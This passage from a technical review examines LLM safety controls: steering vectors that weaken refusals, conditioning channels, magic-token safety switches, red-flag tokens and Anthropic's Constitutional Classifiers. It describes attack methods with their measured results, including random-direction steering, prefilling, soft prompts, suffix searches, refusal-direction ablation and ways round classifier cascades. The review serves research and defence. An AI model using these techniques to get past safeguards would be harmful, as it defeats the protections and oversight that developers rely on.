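If the explanation is right, the vectors that point most strongly against the refusal direction should raise attack success most. Li and colleagues compared each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with the change in attack success as they increased the steering strength. With the template that dictates the opening, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 on five of the six models. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no correlation with that template, but it did with the other template (−0.94) and with plain requests (−0.82). Each correlation is based on only nine vectors, so one or two outliers could change it a lot, but the same result on so many models is unlikely to be due to chance.

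To test whether the overlap causes the harm or only correlates with it, Li and colleagues also removed the overlap from the vectors, as in the example. With the same template, the average absolute change in attack success shrank from 20.6 to 17.4 points on Qwen2.5-14B and from 12.7 to 10.2 on Qwen2.5-32B. On most models the reduction was between 15% and 25%. The overlap therefore seems to cause part of the harm, but about four-fifths of the effect remained without it.

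The cosine predicts the harm well, yet removing the overlap reduces it only slightly. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, and a vector that points against the one they measured may tend to point against the others too, which the correction leaves untouched. Later layers may also restore what the correction removed. Measurement noise adds to the remaining change, since one changed reply in 100 requests moves the rate by one percentage point. The drop in average change from 1.5 to 1.2 points on Llama-2-7B with plain requests therefore means very little.

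Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap, but the evidence is mixed. With the template that forbids refusal wording, the average change grew with each increase in size across the four Qwen models. With the other template, the average change was smaller for the 32-billion-parameter model than for the 14-billion-parameter one.

### How refusal steering works inside the model

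Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how a refusal vector produces its effect in three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They ran each model with and without the vector and estimated how much of the difference in the next token passed through each connection between the model's components. Then they reset all but the most important connections to their unsteered values. Keeping about a tenth of the connections was enough to reproduce 85% of the effect.

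On two of the models, they compared three refusal vectors, one computed by difference of means and two found by training. The vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, yet their important connections overlapped by about 90% or more. The connections found for one vector also worked for the others.

This makes the leftover harm in Li and colleagues' experiment less surprising. If two vectors with a cosine of 0.10 can both control refusal, a vector could still affect refusals after its component along one refusal direction is removed. The link is indirect, because Cheng and colleagues studied only vectors built to control refusal, and nobody has shown that a JSON vector acts through the same connections.

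Cheng and colleagues also found that the vector works mainly by changing the content that attention copies, rather than which positions it copies from. At each token position, attention assigns weights to the earlier positions and copies content from them according to those weights. When the researchers froze all these weights at their unsteered values, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance.

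Cheng and colleagues could set 85% to 96% of the vector's entries to zero and keep most of the effect, and the three vectors shared some of the entries that mattered. A developer might protect refusals by setting those entries to zero in other steering vectors, but the experiments did not test this.

### Random vectors

The results of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) in *The Rogue Scalpel* are harder to explain by overlap. They steered models with 1,000 random directions, which represent no behaviour, and sent them the harmful requests from JailbreakBench. On average, Llama-3-8B complied with 17% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B with 10%. Across models and prompts, they reported that random steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The version presented at the ICLR 2026 conference lowers this range to between 1% and 13%, so the 17% for Llama-3-8B has presumably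 come down too.

They also tried 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many directions that each tend to track one recognisable concept. In the 2025 version, these directions made Llama-3.1-8B comply with 11% of the harmful requests. The most damaging one, labelled "brand identity", made the model comply with 49 of the 100 requests. In the first version, they called such directions more dangerous than random ones, by 2 to 4 points on a single request, but in the conference version they call the danger comparable.

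Screening steering vectors in advance would be difficult. A vector that made the model comply with one harmful request was only slightly more likely than other vectors to make it comply with another, so a developer who tested a vector on a dozen harmful requests could easily miss the ones it would make the model answer.

With 1,600 activations, as in GPT-2-XL, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√1600 = 0.025 with the refusal direction, and is as likely to point towards refusal as away from it. Directions that strengthen refusal don't change the measured compliance rate, because it can't fall below 0%. Those that weaken refusal can do so only through this very small overlap.

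However, Korznikov and colleagues steered very strongly, using vectors between 0.75 and 2 times as long as the average activation. Strength alone might weaken refusals, because these models rescale their activations before each layer processes them. If a random vector is at right angles to the activation and twice as long, the sum is √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 times as long as the original. Rescaling then shrinks the original activation to 45% of its size. In the two-entry example, a request with a refusal component of 2 would end up at 0.9, just below the threshold, even if the steering vector had no overlap with the refusal direction. This is only a possible explanation, since Korznikov and colleagues left the mechanism to later research.

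Some hosted services let users steer a model. Korznikov and colleagues used one to apply the "brand identity" direction at the default settings, and the model complied with harmful requests. They had picked the worst of 1,000 directions, so the result shows that default settings can cause harm, but not that they usually do. An attacker with this access can also search for vectors that weaken refusals. Korznikov and colleagues combined random vectors that had led to compliance with one request, which raised Falcon3-7B's compliance with other requests from 5.7% to 63.4%.

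### Smaller strengths and corrected vectors

Developers can steer more gently, which weakens refusals less but also reduces the intended effect. In the two-entry example, halving the strength leaves the request with jailbreak text at 1.1, so the model refuses it. It also halves the JSON effect, and a slightly better jailbreak that starts at 1.1 before steering would still get through. Li and colleagues charted attack success at several strengths, but not how strongly the trait appeared at each one, so their charts don't show how much of the trait is lost by steering more gently.

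Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength for each method with safety in mind, taking the setting with the largest gap between harmless-looking requests answered and harmful requests answered. The losses in their table still occurred at those settings because the harmful requests they used for tuning contained no jailbreak texts. They could have included some, but they warn that a vector tuned against known jailbreaks may not withstand new ones.

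A developer can also build the vector from different examples. Xiong and colleagues computed a safety-aware vector from 50 harmless requests paired with helpful answers and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals. These are the results on Llama-3-8B:

| Steering | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Harmful requests answered under CoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 73% |
| Compliance vector | 0% | 36% | 93% |
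| Safety-aware vector | 1% | 5% | 76% |

The new vector avoided nearly all of the harm. It is impossible to tell whether it still reduced over-refusal, because the unsteered model refused only two of the 100 harmless requests. Gemma-7B would have been a better test, since compliance steering had cut its over-refusal by 17 points, but Xiong and colleagues report results for the safety-aware vector only on Llama-3-8B.

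Goyal and Daumé had less success with a similar idea. They computed steering vectors with and without refusals of harmful requests among the examples. With difference-of-means vectors, the jailbreak score on Llama-3.1-8B fell by 28 points whether or not the refusals were included. On Llama-3.2-3B, it fell by 15 points with the refusals and 9 without them.

The extra examples did help a vector trained directly on model answers, reducing its jailbreak loss on Qwen2.5-7B from 22 points to 5. But they also removed the vector's benefit. On a harder set of harmless requests, the original vector had raised the model's answer rate by 36 points compared with no steering, while the new one lowered it by 2 points. The new vector also lowered the MMLU score from 0.62 to 0.33.

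One of the five methods that Goyal and Daumé tested finds the direction behind mistaken refusals, subtracts its overlap with the direction behind justified ones, and removes what is left from the activations. It gave a better trade-off than difference of means, reducing the jailbreak loss from 16 points to 12 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 15 to 9 on Llama-3.2-3B, with similar gains on the harder harmless requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the loss fell only from 28 points to 25. The two methods also differ in how they change the activations, so the subtraction may not account for all of the improvement. As in Li and colleagues' results, removing one direction prevented some of the harm but left most of it.

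Of these corrections, only the safety-aware vector was tested against an adaptive attack, while the others were tested on fixed texts. Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers red-team the steered model before release and again whenever they change the vector, layer or strength.

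## Conditioning built in during training, and attempts to counter it

A conditioned model learns during training to predict text with the help of a signal, whereas a steering vector is applied to a model that learned to predict text without it. Castillo and colleagues argue that this difference makes conditioning harder to undo.

### The argument from context

An ordinary model averages its prediction over the kinds of text that the context could belong to, so whoever writes the context can shift the prediction. Suppose the training text comes from Wikipedia and Reddit, and an insult comes next 0.1% of the time on Wikipedia and 10% of the time on Reddit. The context so far gives Wikipedia a probability of 95%, so the odds of Reddit are 1 to 19. Somebody then adds sentences that are each three times as likely to appear on Reddit as on Wikipedia. By Bayes' rule, each sentence triples the odds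 of Reddit, which raises the predicted probability of an insult.

| Sentences added | Probability of Reddit | Chance of an insult, ordinary model | Chance of an insult, source set to Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 32% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 81% | 8.1% | 0.1% |

Four sentences make the ordinary model about 14 times as likely to produce an insult, but have no effect on the model that receives the source as an input.

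The last column stays constant only because the example assumes that the added sentences don't affect how often insults occur within each source. In practice, if the added text opens a quotation from an angry forum post, an insult might follow 5% of the time even in a Wikipedia article.

### Markers in the training text

The simplest way to supply a signal is to write it into the training text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on documents preceded by their web addresses. The addresses are left out near the end of training so that the models also work without them. Adding a suitable address to the prompt can then reduce harmful output.

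Korbak and colleagues, whose "good" and "bad" markers came two years earlier, also tested their models against an adversary. Over ten rounds, InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, wrote prompts meant to draw out offensive text or personal data, using the most successful earlier prompts as examples. After the tenth round, the conditioned models still scored up to ten times better than ordinary ones. But their scores worsened from round to round without levelling off, so a longer attack would probably have done more damage.

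Filtering the bad text out of the training data gave similar robustness. The main advantage of markers was that the models kept more of their general ability. The timing of the markers also mattered. On personal data, a model given them only late in training did as badly after one round as the fully conditioned model did after ten. All these models were very small.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful training text, so that the model learned to predict the tag near such content. As the model writes, the software compares several possible continuations and drops those likely to be followed by the tag. The full method, which also included training on rewritten harmful texts and examples of refusals, reduced attack success from 38.8% to 8.4%.

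Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found that the best time to introduce such a tag can differ for control and for resistance to attack. They introduced the same recipe at the start of training, after 20% of it or after 60%, in models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models trained with the tag from the start were safest when the software used it to choose continuations, but those that got it after 20% or 60% of training were better at resisting hostile text that an attacker had optimised with gradients and appended to a request (a suffix).

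### Secret switches

Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, fine-tuned a finished model, Qwen3-8B, to switch between three types of reply. For each risky request, the model itself wrote a safe and constructive reply, an unfiltered reply and a refusal. They then trained it to give each type when the system prompt contained that type's random eight-character string. The provider sets the string on its server, and customers never see it.

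The switches usually worked on five English test sets. The safe setting produced safe, constructive replies 95.8% of the time, the refusal setting produced refusals 88.6% of the time, and the unfiltered setting, intended for internal red-teaming, produced unsafe replies 67.8% of the time.

Si and colleagues report that their model's safety score fell by 3.8% when they switched from ordinary risky requests to jailbreaks, compared with an average of 21.5% for other models. The score gives full marks for a safe and useful reply, half marks for a refusal and none for an unsafe reply. These are the English results:

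| Model | Ordinary risky requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 89.6 | 69.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the safe replies only, no switch | 99.0 | 91.4 |
| The same, plus preference training, no switch | 99.6 | 97.8 |
| Fine-tuned with switches, set to safe | 99.7 | 95.5 |

The switch can't be the main source of the robustness, since a model without one did slightly better on jailbreaks. A version trained on English and Chinese data scored 94.3 on the English jailbreaks with the safe string, 87.4 with no system prompt and 83.4 with a wrong string. Even without a string, it kept nearly three-quarters of its improvement over the original model, so most of the benefit came from the training examples and the rest from the string.

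The jailbreaks were a fixed set, and none targeted the switch. An attacker would want the string that turns on the unfiltered setting. Guessing it is impractical, because eight lower-case letters and digits allow 2.8 trillion combinations, and a leaked customer-facing prompt would reveal only the safe string. But an insider might know the unfiltered string, and someone with a copy of the weights could search for an input that has the same effect. Si and colleagues didn't test either case, or what happens when a customer types the unfiltered string into an ordinary message.

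### Warning tokens

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, fine-tuned three open models to flag their own harmful output by producing a special token, the red flag. Two further training terms kept the models' other predictions close to what they had been, both on harmless conversations and after a red flag. The provider monitors the flag's probability at every token and can stop the reply when that probability passes a threshold.

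The flag addresses a weakness of ordinary refusals, which a model usually makes in its first few words. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the reply so that the model appears to have already agreed to help. The model may then never refuse, but it can still raise the flag later. Xhonneux and colleagues counted either a refusal or a flag as a successful defence. By that measure, on 159 harmful requests, their models stopped nearly all prefilling attacks and nearly all attempts to get an answer by asking up to 16 times. The flag also worked when a harmful request followed a long harmless conversation, although the training examples had only one exchange each.

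Attacks on the models' internals had mixed results. Removing the refusal direction from the activations suppressed the flag on Mistral and Phi-3.5 but not on Llama 3.2 3B. Soft prompts produced coherent harmful replies on Mistral but often produced incoherent text on Llama, which makes the Llama result hard to interpret. These attacks matter less for a flag than for other controls, because anyone who can edit activations is running the model and can ignore the flag.

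A more relevant gap is that the soft prompts were optimized only to make the model agree to help. An adaptive attack would also try to keep the flag's probability low. A customer without access to the weights could attempt this by rewording requests and noting which replies the provider cuts off, but Xhonneux and colleagues did not test that.

### A separate control channel

Magic strings and source addresses travel in the same text channel as everything a customer types. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a model with this design can't prevent prompt injection perfectly unless something enforces a separation between control and data. One reason is that the model can't reliably recover where a token came from once instructions and data share a representation.

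*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks the origin of each token by rotating the embeddings of data tokens, so the same word has a different embedding as an instruction than as data. The resulting models did better on prompt-injection tests, even without dedicated safety training. Castillo and colleagues remove the control signal from the text entirely. Their main model, Mancelle-3B, has 3 billion parameters.

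Castillo and colleagues first had to label 54 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the categories from another model, Gemma 3 4B, rather than choosing them by hand. A sparse autoencoder had already split that model's activations into 65,536 features. They discarded the unclear features, merged similar ones and kept 844 units, each described in words. They then cut the web pages into segments of 128 tokens and recorded which units were active in each. The signal for a segment lists some of the active units as positive and some of the inactive ones as negative, and leaves out the rest.

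A separate stack of layers, the encoder, processes this signal. The decoder, which generates the text, receives the encoder's output at every layer through cross-attention. The encoder receives nothing back from the text, so the customer's words can't alter the signal once the encoder has it.

A model could still learn to ignore the channel. Suppose a passage can continue in two ways and the signal identifies the right one. If the context leaves both equally likely, the signal saves the model one bit of uncertainty. If the context already gives one of them a probability of 99%, the signal saves only 0.08 bits on average, and training gives the model little reason to use it. In general, the most the signal can save is

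I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the continuation Y, given the context C alone or the context and the signal F.

To increase this saving, Castillo and colleagues spliced the training text by attaching a continuation from elsewhere at 15% of the boundaries between segments. At these points the context is misleading, but the signal is still correct. They also listed as negative the units that the original continuation would have activated most strongly compared with the spliced one. In a test on smaller models, splicing made full-strength steering 12.2% stronger without reducing fluency, but it made no clear difference to robustness against hostile suffixes.

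When the model writes a reply, it has no finished text from which to compute a signal, so it predicts the units for the next segment from the text so far. To steer it, the developer mixes this prediction with a signal for the desired concept. The mix ranges from only the prediction at strength 0 to only the concept signal at strength 6.

The prediction reintroduces the problem from the Wikipedia example. Without steering, the signal is predicted from the context, so whoever writes the context can influence it. The channel protects a behaviour only to the extent that the developer overrides the prediction.

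### Attacks through the prompt

The concepts in the tests are topics and kinds of wording. When steered at full strength towards loans and mortgages, the model explained the price of Kobe beef in terms of liquidity premiums and credit risk. The attacker tries to stop the model from answering this way by adding text to the end of the user's question.

In the suffix search, a language model proposed up to eight texts per concept. For the second attack, Castillo and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each concept and method, rewarding it for removing the concept while keeping the reply fluent. Both attackers had access only to replies. For the third attack, they used gradients to optimise a soft prompt of four positions. The table gives concept scores, on the scale from 0 to 2, before and after each attack. The two fine-tuned Pythia models are controls.

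| Model and method | Suffix search | Trained attacker | Free soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, conditioning | 1.33 → 1.23 | 1.38 → 1.33 | 1.30 → 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 1.24 → 0.32 | 1.22 → 0.27 | 1.25 → 0.56 |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 1.22 → 0.24 | 1.20 → 0.35 | 1.22 → 0.41 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow an instruction | 1.66 → 1.41 | 1.65 → 1.14 | 1.66 → 0.56 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow a list of units | 1.26 → 0.92 | 1.23 → 1.01 | 1.23 → 0.44 |

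Under the suffix search, conditioning kept 92% of its score, while prompt steering kept 26% on Qwen and 19% on SmolLM3. A single proposal halved the prompt's effect on both. The trained attacker broke 2 of 37 steered concepts on the conditioned model, 37 of 39 on Qwen and 36 of 38 on SmolLM3. Conditioning kept 81% under the free soft prompt and 91% when Castillo and colleagues restricted the soft prompt to mixtures of real tokens.

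The developer can also compute the conditioning signal from a one-sentence description instead of 144 examples. This version kept 88% of its score under the suffix search and 81% under the free soft prompt, and the trained attacker broke 1 of 33 concepts. The robustness therefore doesn't depend on a carefully fitted signal for each concept.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompts. Castillo and colleagues put the steering instruction at the start of the user's message and the hostile text at the end, so the model received two conflicting instructions that seemed to come from one person. It mostly followed the second. The sports shop would put its instruction in the system prompt, which developers often train models to prioritize. That instruction might keep more of its effect, although the model would still read it in the same input as the customer's text.

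In tests by Castillo and colleagues, typed suffixes weakened the prompt's effect more than free soft prompts did, which contradicts their description of the soft-prompt attack as an upper bound on what typed text can achieve. On Qwen, typed suffixes left 26% of the effect and soft prompts left 45%, and on SmolLM3 the figures were 19% and 34%. The gradient search evidently missed attacks that a language model could write in plain English. It also had a harder task, because it was optimised on training examples and tested on new questions, while the suffix search was optimised on the test questions themselves. The 81% was therefore measured against one strong attack, and a different attack might leave less.

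### What the control models isolate

Mancelle-3B is about the same size as Qwen and SmolLM3, but it was trained on much less text, and its data and architecture differ from theirs in ways besides the control channel. It was also trained on 361,000 conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini wrote each reply around a random concept. Training on those conversations alone might have made the model stick to a concept.

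To test this, Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Pythia-2.8B on the same steered conversations. One version received the concept in the prompt as an instruction, and the other received it as a list of units with levels. The instruction version steered more strongly than the conditioned model, Mancelle-3B. Under the suffix search it kept 85% of its score and still finished above Mancelle-3B. Judged on that attack alone, fine-tuning would seem to give the same robustness for less compute.

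The results differ for the other attacks. The trained attacker broke 21 of the fine-tuned model's 47 steered concepts. The free soft prompt left the fine-tuned model with only 33% of its score (95% interval 26% to 41%), compared with a 95% interval of 74% to 89% for the conditioned model. The steered conversations therefore don't explain the conditioned model's robustness to soft prompts.

The gap between 85% and 33% may also reflect a limit of the suffix search. A typed request to avoid a topic works only if the model understands it and acts on it, so a model that follows instructions poorly can look robust. Castillo and colleagues give this explanation for a set of smaller models that all resisted the suffix search about equally well. It could also account for part of the 92%, but it is less likely to explain the 81%, because soft prompts don't have to make sense as instructions.

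A second set of controls tests the architecture. Castillo and colleagues trained a smaller conditioned model, with 412 million parameters, and two ordinary models on the same documents with the same recipe. One ordinary model has nearly the same number of parameters (399 million). The other has the same decoder but no encoder or cross-attention (286 million parameters). These comparisons rule out model size and a better decoder as explanations.

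After each of the four attacks on the input, the conditioned model's concept score was between 1.25 and 1.50, while no steering method on either ordinary model scored above 0.93. But none of those methods had started above 0.91, so the ordinary models kept a similar share of their scores. At this size, the experiment shows that conditioning gives much stronger control, which remains stronger after an attack, but not that conditioning loses a smaller share of its score.

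The ordinary models were also at a disadvantage because they learned from the same spliced text without the signals that explain the splices. The splicing test suggests this made them harder to steer.

Neither set of controls separates the two main ideas, early conditioning and a separate channel for the signal. The Pythia models received their signal late and in the text, while Mancelle-3B received it early and through its own channel. Training a model from the start with the same 844 units written into its text would show how much the separate channel adds, and adding an encoder to a finished model would show how much early training adds. Without these experiments, the 81% is evidence only for the two ideas combined.

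### Attacks on the model's internals

In most language models, a token supplies only its embedding. In Mancelle-3B, it also supplies 14 lists of numbers, called value embeddings, which go directly into every other layer. In the main soft-prompt attack, Castillo and colleagues let the attacker choose only the ordinary embedding, and the software derived the value embeddings from it. They did this to keep the comparison with the other models fair, since those models have no value embeddings.

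When the attacker could choose all 15 lists, the concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38, or 28% of its original value. The score without any steering is about 0.27, so only about a tenth of the steering's contribution survived. Tests on 20 concepts traced the damage to the value embeddings. Optimising only those left 25% of the score, while optimising only the ordinary embedding left 77%.

No customer could type these inputs, because more than a third of the numbers in the optimised value embeddings lay outside the range that real tokens cover. An attacker needs a copy of the model and control over its internals, much as with editing activations. The attack would matter little for the shop's website, but it removes most of the protection from a model that anyone can download.

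Castillo and colleagues also attacked the activations by subtracting a difference-of-means direction for the concept. They measured how much of the concept score they could remove while keeping fluency at or above 80% of its starting value. They could remove 39% for conditioning (95% interval 17% to 46%), but only 11% for prompt steering on Qwen and 16% on SmolLM3. Conditioning was therefore less robust than prompting here, the reverse of the ranking under text attacks, although the intervals overlap slightly. Which method is more robust depends on the attacker's access.

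### The predicted signal and the quality of replies

An attacker could also target the model's prediction of its own signal. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile text could distort this prediction, though they expect this to require access to the weights. In the trained attack, they recomputed the signal for every attacked message, so the suffix could affect it. But they attacked at strength 6, where the concept's signal replaces the prediction in the reply, so distorting the prediction would do little to help the attack. At strength 4, the prediction would make up a third of the mixture. A developer who chose a lower strength to get more natural replies would need a separate test.

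Mancelle-3B's replies are also worse than those of the stronger models. At full strength, its fluency score was 0.97, compared with 1.57 for Qwen and 1.45 for SmolLM3 under prompt steering. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, it scored 35%, the Pythia model fine-tuned without steered conversations scored 39%, and the other two models scored about 57%. That gap is weak evidence about the effect of conditioning, because Qwen and SmolLM3 had trained on over 20 times as much text.

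Castillo and colleagues made nearly ten passes over their labelled text to reduce the amount they had to label, and they attribute the gap with Pythia to this repetition. Labelling enough text for a single pass would have taken about half as much computing power as the training itself. But repetition may not fully explain the gap. The smaller conditioned model scored 0.15 on a combined set of benchmarks, while the ordinary model with the same decoder scored 0.21, although both had trained on the same documents for the same number of steps.

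### From topics to refusals

All the attacks tried to remove a topic or style that the developer had added. The shop needs the opposite test, in which its assistant should leave out diagnoses and the attacker tries to bring them in. Castillo and colleagues tested steering away from a concept, but without an attacker. Reversing the signal for the concept worked best, and suppressed it with less loss of fluency than other methods. Describing the absence of the concept in words led the model to pick up the concept and write about it more. A developer who typed "no medical advice" into this interface might therefore get more medical advice.

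They also didn't test whether the channel can make the model refuse harmful requests, which is a different task from keeping a reply about beef full of financial terms. The financial topic can survive an attack if traces of it remain throughout the reply, but an attempt to withhold a dose from someone who keeps asking fails as soon as one reply contains it. Averaging the score over ten replies per concept can hide such a failure.

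## Guardrail modules under red-teaming

Steering and conditioning are meant to change what the generator writes, whereas a guardrail module only has to detect unwanted exchanges. The shop could add one to any of the models described so far, and an attacker would then have to make the generator produce unwanted text and also get that text past the guardrail's classifier.

### Building a guardrail classifier

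Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented guardrails. Their developers begin with a constitution, a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. In their chemical weapons example, Sharma and colleagues permit explaining school chemistry and listing common medications, and prohibit helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. The permitted content is meant to limit over-refusal, since a classifier trained only on prohibited examples might block anything that mentions chemistry.

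A language model without safety training then writes requests for each category in the constitution, with harmful and harmless replies. Software translates and rephrases these examples and combines them with known jailbreak techniques, and another model generates further attacks. The developers add ordinary harmless conversations and fine-tune a language model to label the whole collection. To cover a new threat, they edit the constitution, generate new examples and train again. Llama Guard doesn't need this retraining because it takes its policy as input at run time.

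The finished classifier returns a score, and the developers have to choose the threshold for blocking. They can start from the share of ordinary traffic they are willing to block. For the later systems described below, Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and chose thresholds at which the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of it. With 10,000 conversations, that puts the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. Using the same refusal rate for every classifier keeps one from looking robust merely because it refuses more.

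The budget holds only if traffic resembles the sample and nobody is trying to cause refusals. Three systems with thresholds set this way refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of Anthropic's real traffic. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies attacks that make guardrails for text and images block harmless requests, and notes that earlier work mainly hardened such models against letting harmful requests through.

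### What each classifier can read

An input classifier reads only the customer's message, and an output classifier reads only the reply. An exchange classifier checks the message first, then scores the message and reply together while the generator is still writing.

Suppose the shop's assistant can give two replies to two questions:

| Question | "Please ask a pharmacist" | "Two, every six hours" |
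|---|---|---|
| How many painkillers should I take? | Harmless | Unwanted |
| How many ice packs should I use? | Harmless | Harmless |

Only one of the four exchanges in the table is unwanted. To stop it, an input classifier would have to block every question about painkillers, including those the assistant would have referred to a pharmacist. An output classifier would have to block the second reply even when it concerns ice packs. No pair of separate thresholds avoids both mistakes, because the exchange is unwanted only when that question and reply occur together, and each classifier receives just one of them. An exchange classifier receives both, so it can block the unwanted exchange without blocking the other three.

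Sharma and colleagues found attacks that exploit this gap by spreading the harm across the message and the reply, so that each looks acceptable by itself. The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers, which checked the two separately, was vulnerable to these attacks.

### The first test

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported on a prototype of that first generation. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most requests in a domain. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

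This prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A version with an acceptable refusal rate, which added 0.38 percentage points of refusals, was tested with automated attacks rather than by human testers. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers.

A software error let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a reply, which made it appear that one participant had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later wrote that participants in a bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak. Since the 2025 paper reports none, this probably refers to a later round of testing.

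### Did the exchange classifier halve the vulnerabilities?

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Sharma and colleagues, January 2026) compares four systems. Red-teamers tried to get each system to answer eight prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Some systems received much more testing than others, so the main measure is vulnerabilities per query.

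The intervals in this table are calculated from the published counts. Computing cost is relative to the first system's classifiers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 | 150% | 0.038% |
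| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The intervals assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate λ per query. The chance of finding k of them in n queries then follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λn) · (λn)ᵏ / k!

An observed count of 13 is compatible with expected counts from 6.9 to 22.2, and an observed count of 2 is compatible with expected counts from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing these counts by the number of queries gives the rates in the table. The exchange classifier's interval contains the older system's entire interval.

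A direct comparison also does not establish the twofold improvement, though that is the best single estimate. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the 921,000 queries sent to the two systems. If both were equally vulnerable, it would account for 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities on average, and for two or fewer about 25% of the time. At 95% confidence, its true rate could be anywhere between one-nineteenth and twice the older system's rate.

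The real uncertainty is even greater. The discoveries aren't fully independent, because a red-teamer who finds one weakness may report several variations of it. The two systems also guarded different generators, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although Sharma and colleagues think this mattered little.

The severity of the attacks shows the same pattern as the rates. On the older system, four attacks got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work by the red-teamers' estimates. On the exchange classifier, one attack did so, after 100 hours. The difference in time is large, but it depends on a single success.

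The three newer systems combined give somewhat stronger evidence, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they had been as vulnerable as the older system, a result at least this favourable would have had about a 4.5% chance. However, the later tests also used newer classifiers, some different questions and larger rewards, so the improvement can't all be credited to reading the message and reply together.

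### Cascades

The exchange classifier cost half as much again to run as the older pair. Sharma and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. The first classifier can afford many false alarms, because its alarms lead to a second check and not to a refusal. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and e is the share of traffic passed on, then

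average cost = c₁ + e·c₂

In the two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. On average, the system therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. It used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but much of this saving came from newer models and better software. The updated second classifier alone used a third as much compute as its predecessor.

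The saving creates a new weak point. The cascade blocks an attack only if both classifiers flag it:

share blocked = share flagged by the first · share of those flagged by the second

If the first classifier flags 95% of attacks and the second, which uses more compute, catches 95% of those, the cascade blocks about 90% of attacks. Attacks that the first classifier misses never reach the second, so Sharma and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collection. A new kind of attack, however, might not resemble that collection.

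### A classifier that reads the generator's activations

The final system replaces the cheap first classifier with an activation classifier. At each token t, it joins the generator's activations from all layers into one long list a, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds the results:

z = w·a + b

A high z means probable harm. The generator has already computed the activations, so computing z adds very little work. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, Sharma and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

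Training is harder than the formula suggests, because each label covers a whole exchange while the classifier has to judge it token by token. Two replies may begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%, since half of the examples containing it have the label "harmful". Sharma and colleagues gave the error at each token a weight that grows with the current score:

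weight at t = e^(z at t) / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

In a two-token reply with scores of −2 and 3, the first token would get 0.7% of the weight and the second 99.3%. The harmless opening of a harmful reply therefore has almost no influence on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless reply has a large one. This weighting suits a system in which one alarm ends the reply. The scores were also averaged over 16 tokens so that a single odd token would not trigger a block.

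The researchers tested the activation classifier on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming by people whose work was not used in training. It almost matched a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than combining two separate classifiers, probably because their errors overlapped less. However, the test used recorded attacks, none of which were designed to deceive an activation classifier.

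### The final system and the outside experts

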